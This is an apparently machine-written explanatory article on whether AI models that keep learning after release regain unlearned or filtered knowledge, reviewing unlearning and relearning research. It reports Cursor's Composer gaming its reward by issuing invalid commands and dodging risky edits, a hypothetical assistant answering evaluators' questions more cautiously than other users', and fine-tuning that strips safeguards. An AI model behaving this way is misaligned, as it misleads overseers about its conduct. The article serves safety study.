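# Whether AI systems that keep learning after release regain removed knowledge and lose implanted beliefs

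## How knowledge is removed from AI systems, and how released systems go on learning

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text. Some of that text contains knowledge that a developer would rather the model did not have, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The developer can delete the knowledge from a finished model, leave it out of the training text, or teach the model something false in its place. Release-time validation means testing such a measure only once, on the version the developer is about to release.

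In continual learning, an AI system keeps learning from new experience after release, without being retrained from scratch. Such a system might regain knowledge that its developer removed or lose a false belief that its developer implanted, and a test at release would not show either change.

### What weights are and what training does to them

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful output. What a model knows therefore depends on its current weights. Engineers call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint.

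Training repeats one small step many times. The software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software then computes the loss, a numerical penalty for prediction errors, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that controls how far the weight moves. After enough steps, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

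Each fact is spread over a great many weights, which also serve other facts. Some methods estimate how much each weight matters to a task, but according to AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, even these do not identify which facts a weight stores. A developer who wants to delete a fact therefore cannot do so directly and can only train the model again, and every further step changes weights that other knowledge depends on. A further, smaller round of training on a finished model is called fine-tuning.

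### Three ways to keep a model ignorant or misinformed

Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge from a model. Suppose a publisher finds that a chatbot recites whole chapters of a novel. Rebuilding the model without the book would cost too much, so the developer trains it on those chapters to make the correct next word less likely rather than more, and mixes in ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

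In data filtering, the developer leaves documents on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A company that builds a homework helper for children might remove every page on making explosives before training begins. The developer has to choose the subject in advance, because changing it later means training the model again. "Removed knowledge" means knowledge that a developer has tried to keep out of a model, by either unlearning or filtering.

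An implanted belief is a claim, usually false, that a developer has deliberately trained a model to treat as true. A firm worried about leaks might fine-tune its office assistant on a few hundred invented memos, all of which give the wrong launch date for a product. If the training works, the assistant gives that date when someone asks and also reasons from it, for instance when it drafts a marketing schedule. (How well current methods write facts into weights is a separate matter.)

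Unlike these methods, training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does when someone asks for it. A user who talks the model out of refusing gets a correct answer. If the knowledge had been successfully removed, the same user would get nothing useful, and if a false belief had been successfully implanted, they would get a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes the knowledge or is only a more thorough kind of refusal.

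Two terms come from that dispute. Benign relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a model is trained on harmless data that does not contain it. Relearning savings are how much faster a model learns something it once knew than something it never knew. Someone who spoke French as a child and forgot it will usually get through a beginners' course quickly, and a model that relearns a "deleted" subject similarly quickly probably still held some trace of it.

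### The routes by which a released system can change

Most large language models today go through a fixed cycle, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights do not change after the freeze, so telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on them. The product around the model can still change, and the developer can replace the model. The table lists the ways a released system can change. The learning stream in its third row is the sequence of conversations, documents and task results from which a deployed system learns.

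| Route | What changes | Who chooses the data | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic new versions | The weights, every few weeks or months | The developer, who may include users' chats | Yes, by going back to the old version, but not fact by fact |
| Customer fine-tuning | Often a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model | The customer | Yes, by detaching the added weights |
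| Continuous weight updates from use | The weights, within hours or faster | Users, through the learning stream, and the developer, who decides what counts as success | Only by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which loses everything learned since |
| Retrieval | The documents the model reads before it answers | Whoever runs the document store or writes the web pages | Yes, by deleting the document |
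| External memory | Notes, logs or documents that the system stores and reads back | The user, and the software that writes the notes | Yes, by deleting the notes and their sources |

The last column matters most for removed knowledge. An operator can delete a retrieved document that turns out to be harmful, but if training has put the same content into the weights, someone has to change the weights to remove that content without losing the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative believes nobody knows how to do this reliably.

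Customer fine-tuning falls in between because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. Transformer compares these to a sticky note in a cookbook. The customer can remove the extra weights later, whereas fine-tuning that changes the original weights can be undone only by restoring a saved copy.

Deleting a memory takes more steps than the table suggests. To make ChatGPT forget a detail, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A note in external memory can also end up in the training data of a later version. According to OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left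 the relevant setting on.

### Which products learned from live use by the end of 2026

No general chatbot from a leading laboratory is known to update its weights continuously from its users' conversations. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones, did not yet learn continually at scale. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese report on continual-learning start-ups first published in July, similarly concluded that no team had yet fully achieved a system in which a model acts, finds a signal in the result and uses it to update its own weights unaided.

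The clearest exception is Tab, a narrow but widely used model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. Each training step needs data from the current model, so the company has to release each new checkpoint to users before the next step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain noted that most other providers release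 a new model every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its larger model, which edits code and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before release. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

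The loop also taught Composer unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

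Cursor's case provides less evidence about removed knowledge than its speed might suggest. The method makes the model's own suggestions more or less likely, and uses the user's code as context rather than as text to memorize. As described, it therefore mainly trains behavior, and the model would pick up facts only indirectly. Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues report testing whether a model regained or lost particular knowledge. Cursor also tests every checkpoint before release, so one could equally call the process a very fast series of new versions.

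The company that updates a model may not be the one that decided what it should not know. Composer 2.5, a later model, starts from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though that phrase does not establish that live use updates Grok's weights. AIgazine, a minor news site, described a weekly cycle of learning from user feedback for the earlier Grok 4.20. The company has not confirmed this, and the cycle described is again a quick succession of tested releases.

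Businesses can now also buy the retraining as a service. The start-up Trajectory takes an openly available model, collects feedback from a customer's own application and retrains the model on it. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists the AI firms Harvey and Rogo among its clients. Engram comes closer to teaching models facts. It trains them on a customer's own information and combines this with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Its early partners include Microsoft and Notion, Quartz (2026) reported. These services are a closer test case for removed knowledge than Cursor, because the customer's documents themselves can enter the model's weights.

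Memory features, which store information outside the model and leave its weights unchanged, are far more common, though their names can cause confusion. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process in which ChatGPT goes through past chats and curates memories from them. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that a 2026 upgrade added a summary users can read and correct. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a feature of the same name for its agents, which are systems that carry out longer tasks by themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and curates the stored notes. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* calls the result "continuous learning" and credits it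 with 97% fewer first-pass errors, a gain that may well be real but comes from the notes.

### Catastrophic forgetting, and the dispute over how soon

The main technical obstacle to continuous weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In a 1989 experiment recounted by AI Engineer, a small network learned the addition facts involving one, and then those involving two. The second round badly disrupted its answers to the first set, even though the two sets did not conflict, because both depended on the same connections. The usual remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones or to penalise changes to weights that mattered before, but methods that protect old learning tend to slow new learning. Larger models also forget, and Transformer mentions some evidence that they forget more. Later learning can also wear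 away the training that makes a model refuse requests or that hides a subject from it, because the effects of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else.

Researchers disagreed through 2025 and 2026 about how soon someone would solve continual learning. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that he expected to last for some years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that August that his company had some evidence the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought the question mattered less than people supposed, because continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

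The dates reflect a disagreement about whether learning has to change a model's weights at all. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that it does, because learning compresses experience, and the compression helps a model to generalise. He considers the alternative that, if a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model could simply hold six months of experience in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. He replies that such a store grows with every user and every task and cannot scale. He adds that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users and at present teaches the model almost nothing. Mind Lab, a Chinese laboratory that Founder Park profiles, similarly argues that notes pile up, contradict one another and need rereading each time, and that no quantity of them gives a model an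 ability it lacks.

Douglas's forecast looks wrong on the public record, unless a coding assistant counts, but research has advanced. In a 2025 paper from MIT, models wrote their own training notes and updated their weights on them. One small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them, according to Mint. In November 2026, a team led from the University of Illinois described a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on a mathematics test. However, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that every session started from the original weights, so the changes did not accumulate, and that three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.

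Mind Lab does not expect either route to replace the other. It would keep facts in documents and memory, and train into the weights only behaviour that recurs and stays stable. If products develop this way, removed knowledge would mostly come back as notes and files, which an operator can read and delete. If Patel is right that experience has to return to the weights, removed knowledge would come back there, and nobody yet knows how to take it out of the weights piece by piece.

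## The main views on whether removal lasts

Researchers who write about continual learning mostly agree that a model whose weights keep changing soon differs from the model its developer tested. They disagree about whether removed knowledge would stay removed as the weights change, and some think a model that never changes is no safer. Few of them have had a continually learning product to study, so they argue largely from fine-tuning experiments, small simulations and invented examples.

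### Tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes its case with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws, and writes secure code by default. Once it is in use, its weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot is no longer the model the evaluators described, although nobody has attacked it.

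CodeBot has learned more about exploiting software because some of its users are security researchers, and it learns from their legitimate discussions of vulnerabilities. It refuses less often because it learns from user satisfaction, and people who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason for asking. It may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and to answer them more cautiously.

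The Initiative applies the same reasoning to tests of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. A result for a frozen model holds until the next version, but a result for a model that keeps learning becomes less reliable over time. The Initiative calls this a half-life but does not estimate its length. Continuous testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safe.

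In a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) made a similar argument about model cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results. The tests examine a static model, so the results may not hold once the model changes, and current tests cost too much to repeat continually. How serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large each update is. In one of Chan's hypothetical cases, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

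Chan's evidence comes from fine-tuning, which she treats as a weak form of continual learning. Training on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. The researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from an assistant back into something like a simple text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages. But both cases concern trained behaviour, so they do not show that deleted knowledge comes back.

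CodeBot has a similar gap. If it learned only from accepted and rejected suggestions, the training would mainly change its behaviour, as with Cursor's models. Its knowledge would drift as the Initiative describes only if it were also trained on the users' own words.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could deliberately make a model unsafe by feeding it poisoned data.

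### Safeguards lose the last move

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of forum posts, see the problem as one of timing. Developers currently apply safeguards after most of the training that could undo them, which the team calls the last-mover advantage. But an agent that keeps learning gets its latest training on the job, from data that nobody chose with safety in mind. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the team compares this to a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever work the agent has.

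Data filtering would lose much of its value. A frozen model can already use filtered material that it finds through a search or that a user pastes in, but it can take in and combine only a limited amount at once. An agent that keeps learning could absorb far more over time. The developer could also screen what the agent learns from, but a malicious user could then supply the material one piece at a time. Today's fine-tuning services are easier to police because the customer submits the whole dataset, so a filter can examine it all at once. The team still expects filtering to help shape a model's dispositions early in training, but not to offer much protection against misuse.

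The team also expects agents to share memories, or even weight updates, because it would be inefficient for each one to learn everything alone. It worries that bad values could spread from one copy of a model to another. If one user retaught an agent removed knowledge, that knowledge could presumably spread to everyone else's agents in the same way.

These problems are much less severe if the agent's updates are bounded and readable. An update is bounded if it cannot take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. It is readable if people can inspect what the agent has learned, which is simplest when the agent stores it as text. A filter can then check what the agent kept, not only what it saw. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favors future agents that resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes its memories in plain language, through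 visible steps, in files that people can edit. One disadvantage of text is that an agent can easily copy the files elsewhere, whereas copying what it has learned in its weights would mean stealing the weights.

The team thinks AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public an agent with unbounded, unreadable updates. The companies would probably keep such agents internal and release tested snapshots of them. But the team expects open-source developers to release unbounded agents once continual learning is widespread, and if those agents were much more capable, the companies might do the same.

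This argument is about agents that do not yet exist, and other safety researchers are divided on it. The team sent about ten of them a survey, which *Perspectives on continual learning* describes as fairly low-effort. Everyone who answered the relevant question expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to fine-tune a model for harm, but the respondents agreed on little else. One said that filtering already matters less because many agents can search the web. Another suggested that companies could filter data as the agent learns, though this might be complicated.

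### Ignorance built in from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) study training-data filtering for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can train these models however they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A safeguard therefore has to survive further training, including by people who want to defeat it.

The argument for filtering depends on what fine-tuning does inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. On this account, it usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes those abilities look as if they have changed, and a little more training on a relevant task revives them. This would explain why attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, since the knowledge would still be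 in the model.

A model that was never trained on the material has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. Anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must teach it from the beginning, which takes suitable text, computing power and time. In the team's experiments, models trained on filtered data still substantially resisted learning the material after further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, very roughly the length of 2,000 books.

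Subramani and colleagues accept this result and call filtering the strongest current defence against hostile fine-tuning, but they doubt that it will protect agents that learn in use. Part of the disagreement is about how efficiently those agents will learn. Subramani's team uses "effective continual learner" to mean one that picks up new abilities efficiently, so it might need far less text than fine-tuning needs today. If it needed anything like 2,000 books on the forbidden subject, a single user could hardly supply them in conversation. A large group of agents that read documents all day and pooled their updates might read that much text, though only a small part of it would be on the subject.

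O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

### Preservation is an engineering problem

In the keynote, Chan also suggests, more hopefully, that if researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways", they may avoid the safety problem as well. When later training wears away a safeguard, the model is forgetting something it learned earlier, and researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting for decades. The developer would treat the safeguard as an earlier task that later learning must not damage. Replaying old examples, protecting important weights, or keeping core beliefs in a part of the model that never changes might prevent that damage.

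Chan borrows a picture from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described a person's beliefs as a web. Experience touches the beliefs at the edge, and those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, change least. Neural networks may already learn in a somewhat similar way, in which case the developer's job is to get the right beliefs into the centre. In updated slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan adds that forgetting is now less of an issue, since large models have more capacity and new learning interferes less with old. (The evidence that Transformer mentions points the other way.)

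Other proposals rely on procedure. *Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other AI systems with bodies, proposes a cycle in which the developer identifies something the system cannot do, collects experience of it, and updates the model offline. The developer then tests the updated model on new tasks, old tasks and safety limits together, and deploys it only if it meets criteria fixed in advance. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a company could give a model a little extra training in its intended character every day before putting it back into service.

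Removed knowledge fits this approach less well than a skill does. A developer can protect a skill by replaying examples of it or limiting changes to the weights that matter to it. If a model never learned something because its training data was filtered, there may be no particular weights to protect, and holding all the weights close to their released values would also obstruct useful learning. Unlearning is an intermediate case, because the developer trained the model to do badly on certain text and could repeat that training. Implanted beliefs fit best. A firm that taught its assistant a false launch date could keep mixing the invented memos into later training, although it would have to do so for as long as the assistant kept learning.

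### Frozen systems are no safer

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reject the assumption that a frozen system is the safe choice. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Developers usually train such a system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Behdin and colleagues argue that this lowers performance whenever the world is too complex for the system to find an ideal way of behaving and a reward signal is still available after release, a condition they call measurable deployment.

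Formally, a system has a set of policies, or ways of behaving, and a learning rule that uses its history to choose among them. A continual learner never stops searching that set. Freezing the model means setting the learning rate η to zero in the update rule w − η · ∂L/∂w. Freezing does no harm if the system has already found the best policy, as one program has for draughts, but Behdin and colleagues think this is rare outside such games.

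They name four reasons why a frozen policy goes out of date:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes.
- Conditions change independently of it, for example through wear or the seasons.
- People change what they want from it, or regulators change the rules.
- Situations arise that its training never covered, including rare disasters.

Behdin and colleagues used a small simulation of wear, in which a system has to swing a rod upright by applying force at a slowly rusting hinge. The rust adds friction equal to the rod's speed times a coefficient that grows roughly with the square of time. They compared a system that kept learning for 250,000 steps with frozen copies of it taken every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner on a clean hinge, but got worse on the rusting one because they had not learned to push hard enough.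 The learner stayed close to the best possible performance as the hinge rusted. The pattern held across 30 runs, but this is a toy problem, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

The paper also gives commercial examples. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began letting its system for matching drivers with riders learn from live results. Lyft credits this change with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. After online training, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

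Behdin and colleagues respond to the safety objection by arguing that freezing a policy is also risky. Developers can test a frozen policy thoroughly, but conditions will change. The policy will then either degrade, perhaps dangerously, or need people to intervene, which carries its own risks. Behdin and colleagues recommend that learning on live systems be monitored continuously, with a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They also note that Lyft ran extensive live experiments before its global launch.

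This argument is strong for skills but applies only partly to removed knowledge. A model's ignorance of how to culture a pathogen does not go out of date as the world changes. The developer's choice of what to remove can go out of date, because research may make a new subject dangerous after release. An implanted false launch date also stops being useful once the product is on sale. In both cases the developer would want to change the model, and Behdin and colleagues suggest that continual learning could help systems adapt to new safety rules.

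Their condition, a reward signal that people can trust, is harder to meet here. Tab earns the same reward for an accepted suggestion whether or not it uses knowledge that someone wanted removed. A system's reward could therefore rise steadily without revealing that a removal had failed.

### The questions on which they part

- Does removal erase knowledge or only hide it? If fine-tuning adds only a wrapper, unlearning leaves the knowledge in place for later training to uncover. Data filtering would then have an advantage that better unlearning methods of the same kind could not match.

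- Does harmless training bring removed knowledge back? CodeBot learns about exploits from people who discuss exploits. Benign relearning would be more worrying, because ordinary work on other subjects would be enough and a filter on the learning stream would find nothing to block.

- Can a model learn filtered knowledge in use? O'Brien's team and Subramani's agree that it can read such knowledge when someone supplies it. They differ over how hard it would be for the model to learn the subject lastingly, which depends on how much relevant text it meets and how much it needs.

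- Does it matter where the learning is stored? Subramani's team places much of its hope in text that people can read and edit. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives some support to the idea that such systems can compete, since models that simply kept past experience in their context did better than dedicated continual-learning mechanisms. Steven Byrnes, whom Subramani's team quotes, thinks text could never be enough for an AI that had to invent whole new fields of knowledge.

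- Do implanted beliefs hold? In Quine's picture, a false belief at the edge of the web should give way when experience contradicts it. But Chan also cites research in which people protect a belief by inventing an extra assumption to explain the conflict away. A model might do either.

- Can a developer constrain updates so that removal lasts? Chan's hope is that methods against forgetting will also protect safeguards. The difficulty is to keep one subject out while the model goes on learning related ones, such as ordinary biology.

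- Can testing keep up? Cursor tests every checkpoint, even at five-hour intervals, but the hypothetical companies in Chan's talk update every minute. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) recommends testing how a system changes over time instead of testing one version. Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose work Subramani's team discusses, propose forecasting those changes from long trial runs, but they warn that small differences in what a system experiences could grow until the forecasts are useless.

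## Is removed knowledge erased or only hidden?

A model may answer a question wrongly because its weights no longer contain the answer, or because they still contain it but the model no longer produces it. A test that only checks answers cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters for a system that keeps learning, because further training may recover an answer that the weights still contain.

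Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as erased only if the weights after unlearning contain no information about it. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, unlearning the year should produce the same weights, apart from the usual randomness of training. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not guess from general knowledge.

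Deeb and Roger accept that making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough for safety, even if it isn't erased. This argument is stronger for a frozen model than for one that keeps learning.

Researchers often compare an unlearned model with a reference model that was never trained on the removed material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves just like the reference model, and calls this an open challenge for large language models. In what the survey calls suppression, the model stops giving the answers to ordinary prompts but may still hold them. In attenuation, the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. The survey classes most methods that adjust weights through the usual training steps as suppression.

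### Relearning savings

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to teach it to the model again and see how quickly the model relearns it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory this way in 1885. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the idea to single facts in a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

Zhou invented 576 facts and kept 192 of them for the final test. Each fact links a made-up subject to one of eight possible answers, as if a fictitious company could have its head office in any of eight cities. The model met each fact under three different histories, in separate training runs:

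- In the "learned" history, it learned the correct link between company and city.
- In the "control" history, it saw the company and the city equally often, in similar sentences, but never learned that one belonged to the other.
- In the "wrong" history, it learned that the company was in one of the other seven cities.

The model then trained on about 3,000 new facts, without any further training on the old ones, and began to forget the old facts. Zhou took the model after 100 steps of this training, when it had forgotten most, and retrained it on each old fact separately.

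The measure of learning is the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives it when choosing among the eight. The gain, g, is the rise in log-odds since retraining began, averaged over checks after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Relearning savings are the difference between two such gains, averaged over all the facts:

S = g(learned) − g(control)

If the model has kept nothing of a fact, S should be about zero. Zhou found savings of 0.177 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), with positive savings in all three repetitions. Early retraining therefore raised the odds of the right answer by a factor about 1.2 times as large for facts that the model had once learned. The wrong history gave no advantage over the control history, with a difference of −0.002. This suggests that mere practice at answering the question does not explain the savings, although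 the competing answer may have masked a small effect.

The model needed just under four updates to learn a typical fact that it had never seen. Zhou also estimated that having learned a fact before saved about 0.69 of an update, or roughly 18%. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the unseen facts were a separate group, and in one of the three repetitions the range of uncertainty included no saving.

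The forgetting was also only partial, since the learned facts still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats over the control facts when retraining began. Zhou could remove the rest of this advantage only with harsher training that damaged the model so badly it could no longer predict ordinary text. The savings remained positive after two statistical adjustments for the advantage. The experiment therefore shows that a model can retain more of a fading fact than its answers show, but not what remains after complete forgetting.

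Savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while performance on the old facts fell and then partly recovered. Over that range, performance poorly predicted how quickly the model would relearn the facts.

### Facts that a model can no longer state

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, examined facts that had disappeared from a model's answers altogether. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when they taught every fact by repeating the same statement, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples for each fact.

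Repetition left 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. The team then measured the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised the logarithm of that probability, and in the median case 69% of the rise remained. For example, if learning had made a sentence 22,000 times as likely, keeping 69% of the rise in the logarithm would leave it about 1,000 times as likely as before learning.

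In these cases, 68.8% of the model's wrong answers contained something it had learned later instead of the old fact. In a separate experiment, the team varied how it taught an original fact and the ten that followed. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original by 37.6 percentage points, while changing how the original was taught made no clear difference. Whether the model gives a fact in its answer may therefore depend heavily on what it has learned since.

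O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence for hidden knowledge indirect. They did not show that anyone could recover the facts, and the later training may have harmed the model's general abilities. Their measure also covers a whole sentence, so part of what remained may be familiarity with a name such as Zorvathine. Zhou's control history controls for that familiarity because it also included the names.

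In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) at the South China University of Technology recovered facts that a model seemed to have lost. They trained the model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

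Zheng and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by briefly retraining the model on questions about half of the original people, then testing it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Even after the model had finished training on new people, the brief retraining brought accuracy on the other half back to 96%. They call this spurious forgetting, because they think the model kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task.

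This kind of recovery is more worrying for removed knowledge than relearning savings are, because in Zheng's experiment facts came back without anyone teaching them again. In Zhou's experiment, someone had to reteach each fact, and the model learned it only somewhat faster.

### Does this carry over to deliberate unlearning?

None of these three experiments involved a developer who wanted the model to forget. Unlearning trains a model against particular facts, so it might remove traces that ordinary forgetting leaves intact. Or it might remove less, because the developer may stop as soon as the answers look wrong.

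Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned facts are erased or only hidden. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. They chose facts that a model cannot infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Retraining could therefore undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it could not teach the model the remaining facts.

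The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. One makes the model less likely to produce the correct text, one disrupts its internal activity when it processes text about the subject, and one trains it on incorrect answers. Each method's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught fifth after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

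The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing among four answers scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the unlearned model would have recovered to about 53%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing would leave it with 28 of the original's 35 points, or about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

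To check that their test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were present. They taught invented birthdays to only the first half of the model's layers, the successive steps through which it processes text, and then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83% on the others. The test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

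In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, which would fit the "wrapper" account that O'Brien and colleagues cite. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. But if they are right, experiments on recently taught facts make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from a model's original training. Zhou and O'Neill's team also used recently taught facts, so their results may understate how firmly older knowledge persists.

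*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning works if it makes a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned the knowledge. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until their outputs were almost identical. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division.

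Here, deliberately removing a whole skill still left savings, even though the outputs matched those of a model that never learned it far more closely than in Zhou's work. A model can therefore behave like one that never learned something and still have a head start in learning it. These models had only 100 million weights, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to larger ones.

### What unlearning changes inside a model

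The internal activity of unlearned models helps explain why the knowledge can return. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models with 7 and 9 billion weights facts about 200 fictitious authors, translated into five languages. They then made the models unlearn the facts about two of the authors and compared each model's internal activity before and after. The activity changed little in the early and middle layers, where different languages appear to share a representation of meaning. It changed mainly in the late layers, which turn that representation into words of a particular language.

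This could explain an odd result. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99% on questions about the chosen authors in Turkish but only 11% in English. Unlearning the facts in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that English questions reached the shared representation even though the model could not express the answers in English.

The team then used a different group of authors to work out how unlearning shifts a model's internal activity, and subtracted that shift while the model was answering. Much of the unlearned knowledge came back without further training. The team tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten facts themselves, so the result shows the most an attacker might recover.

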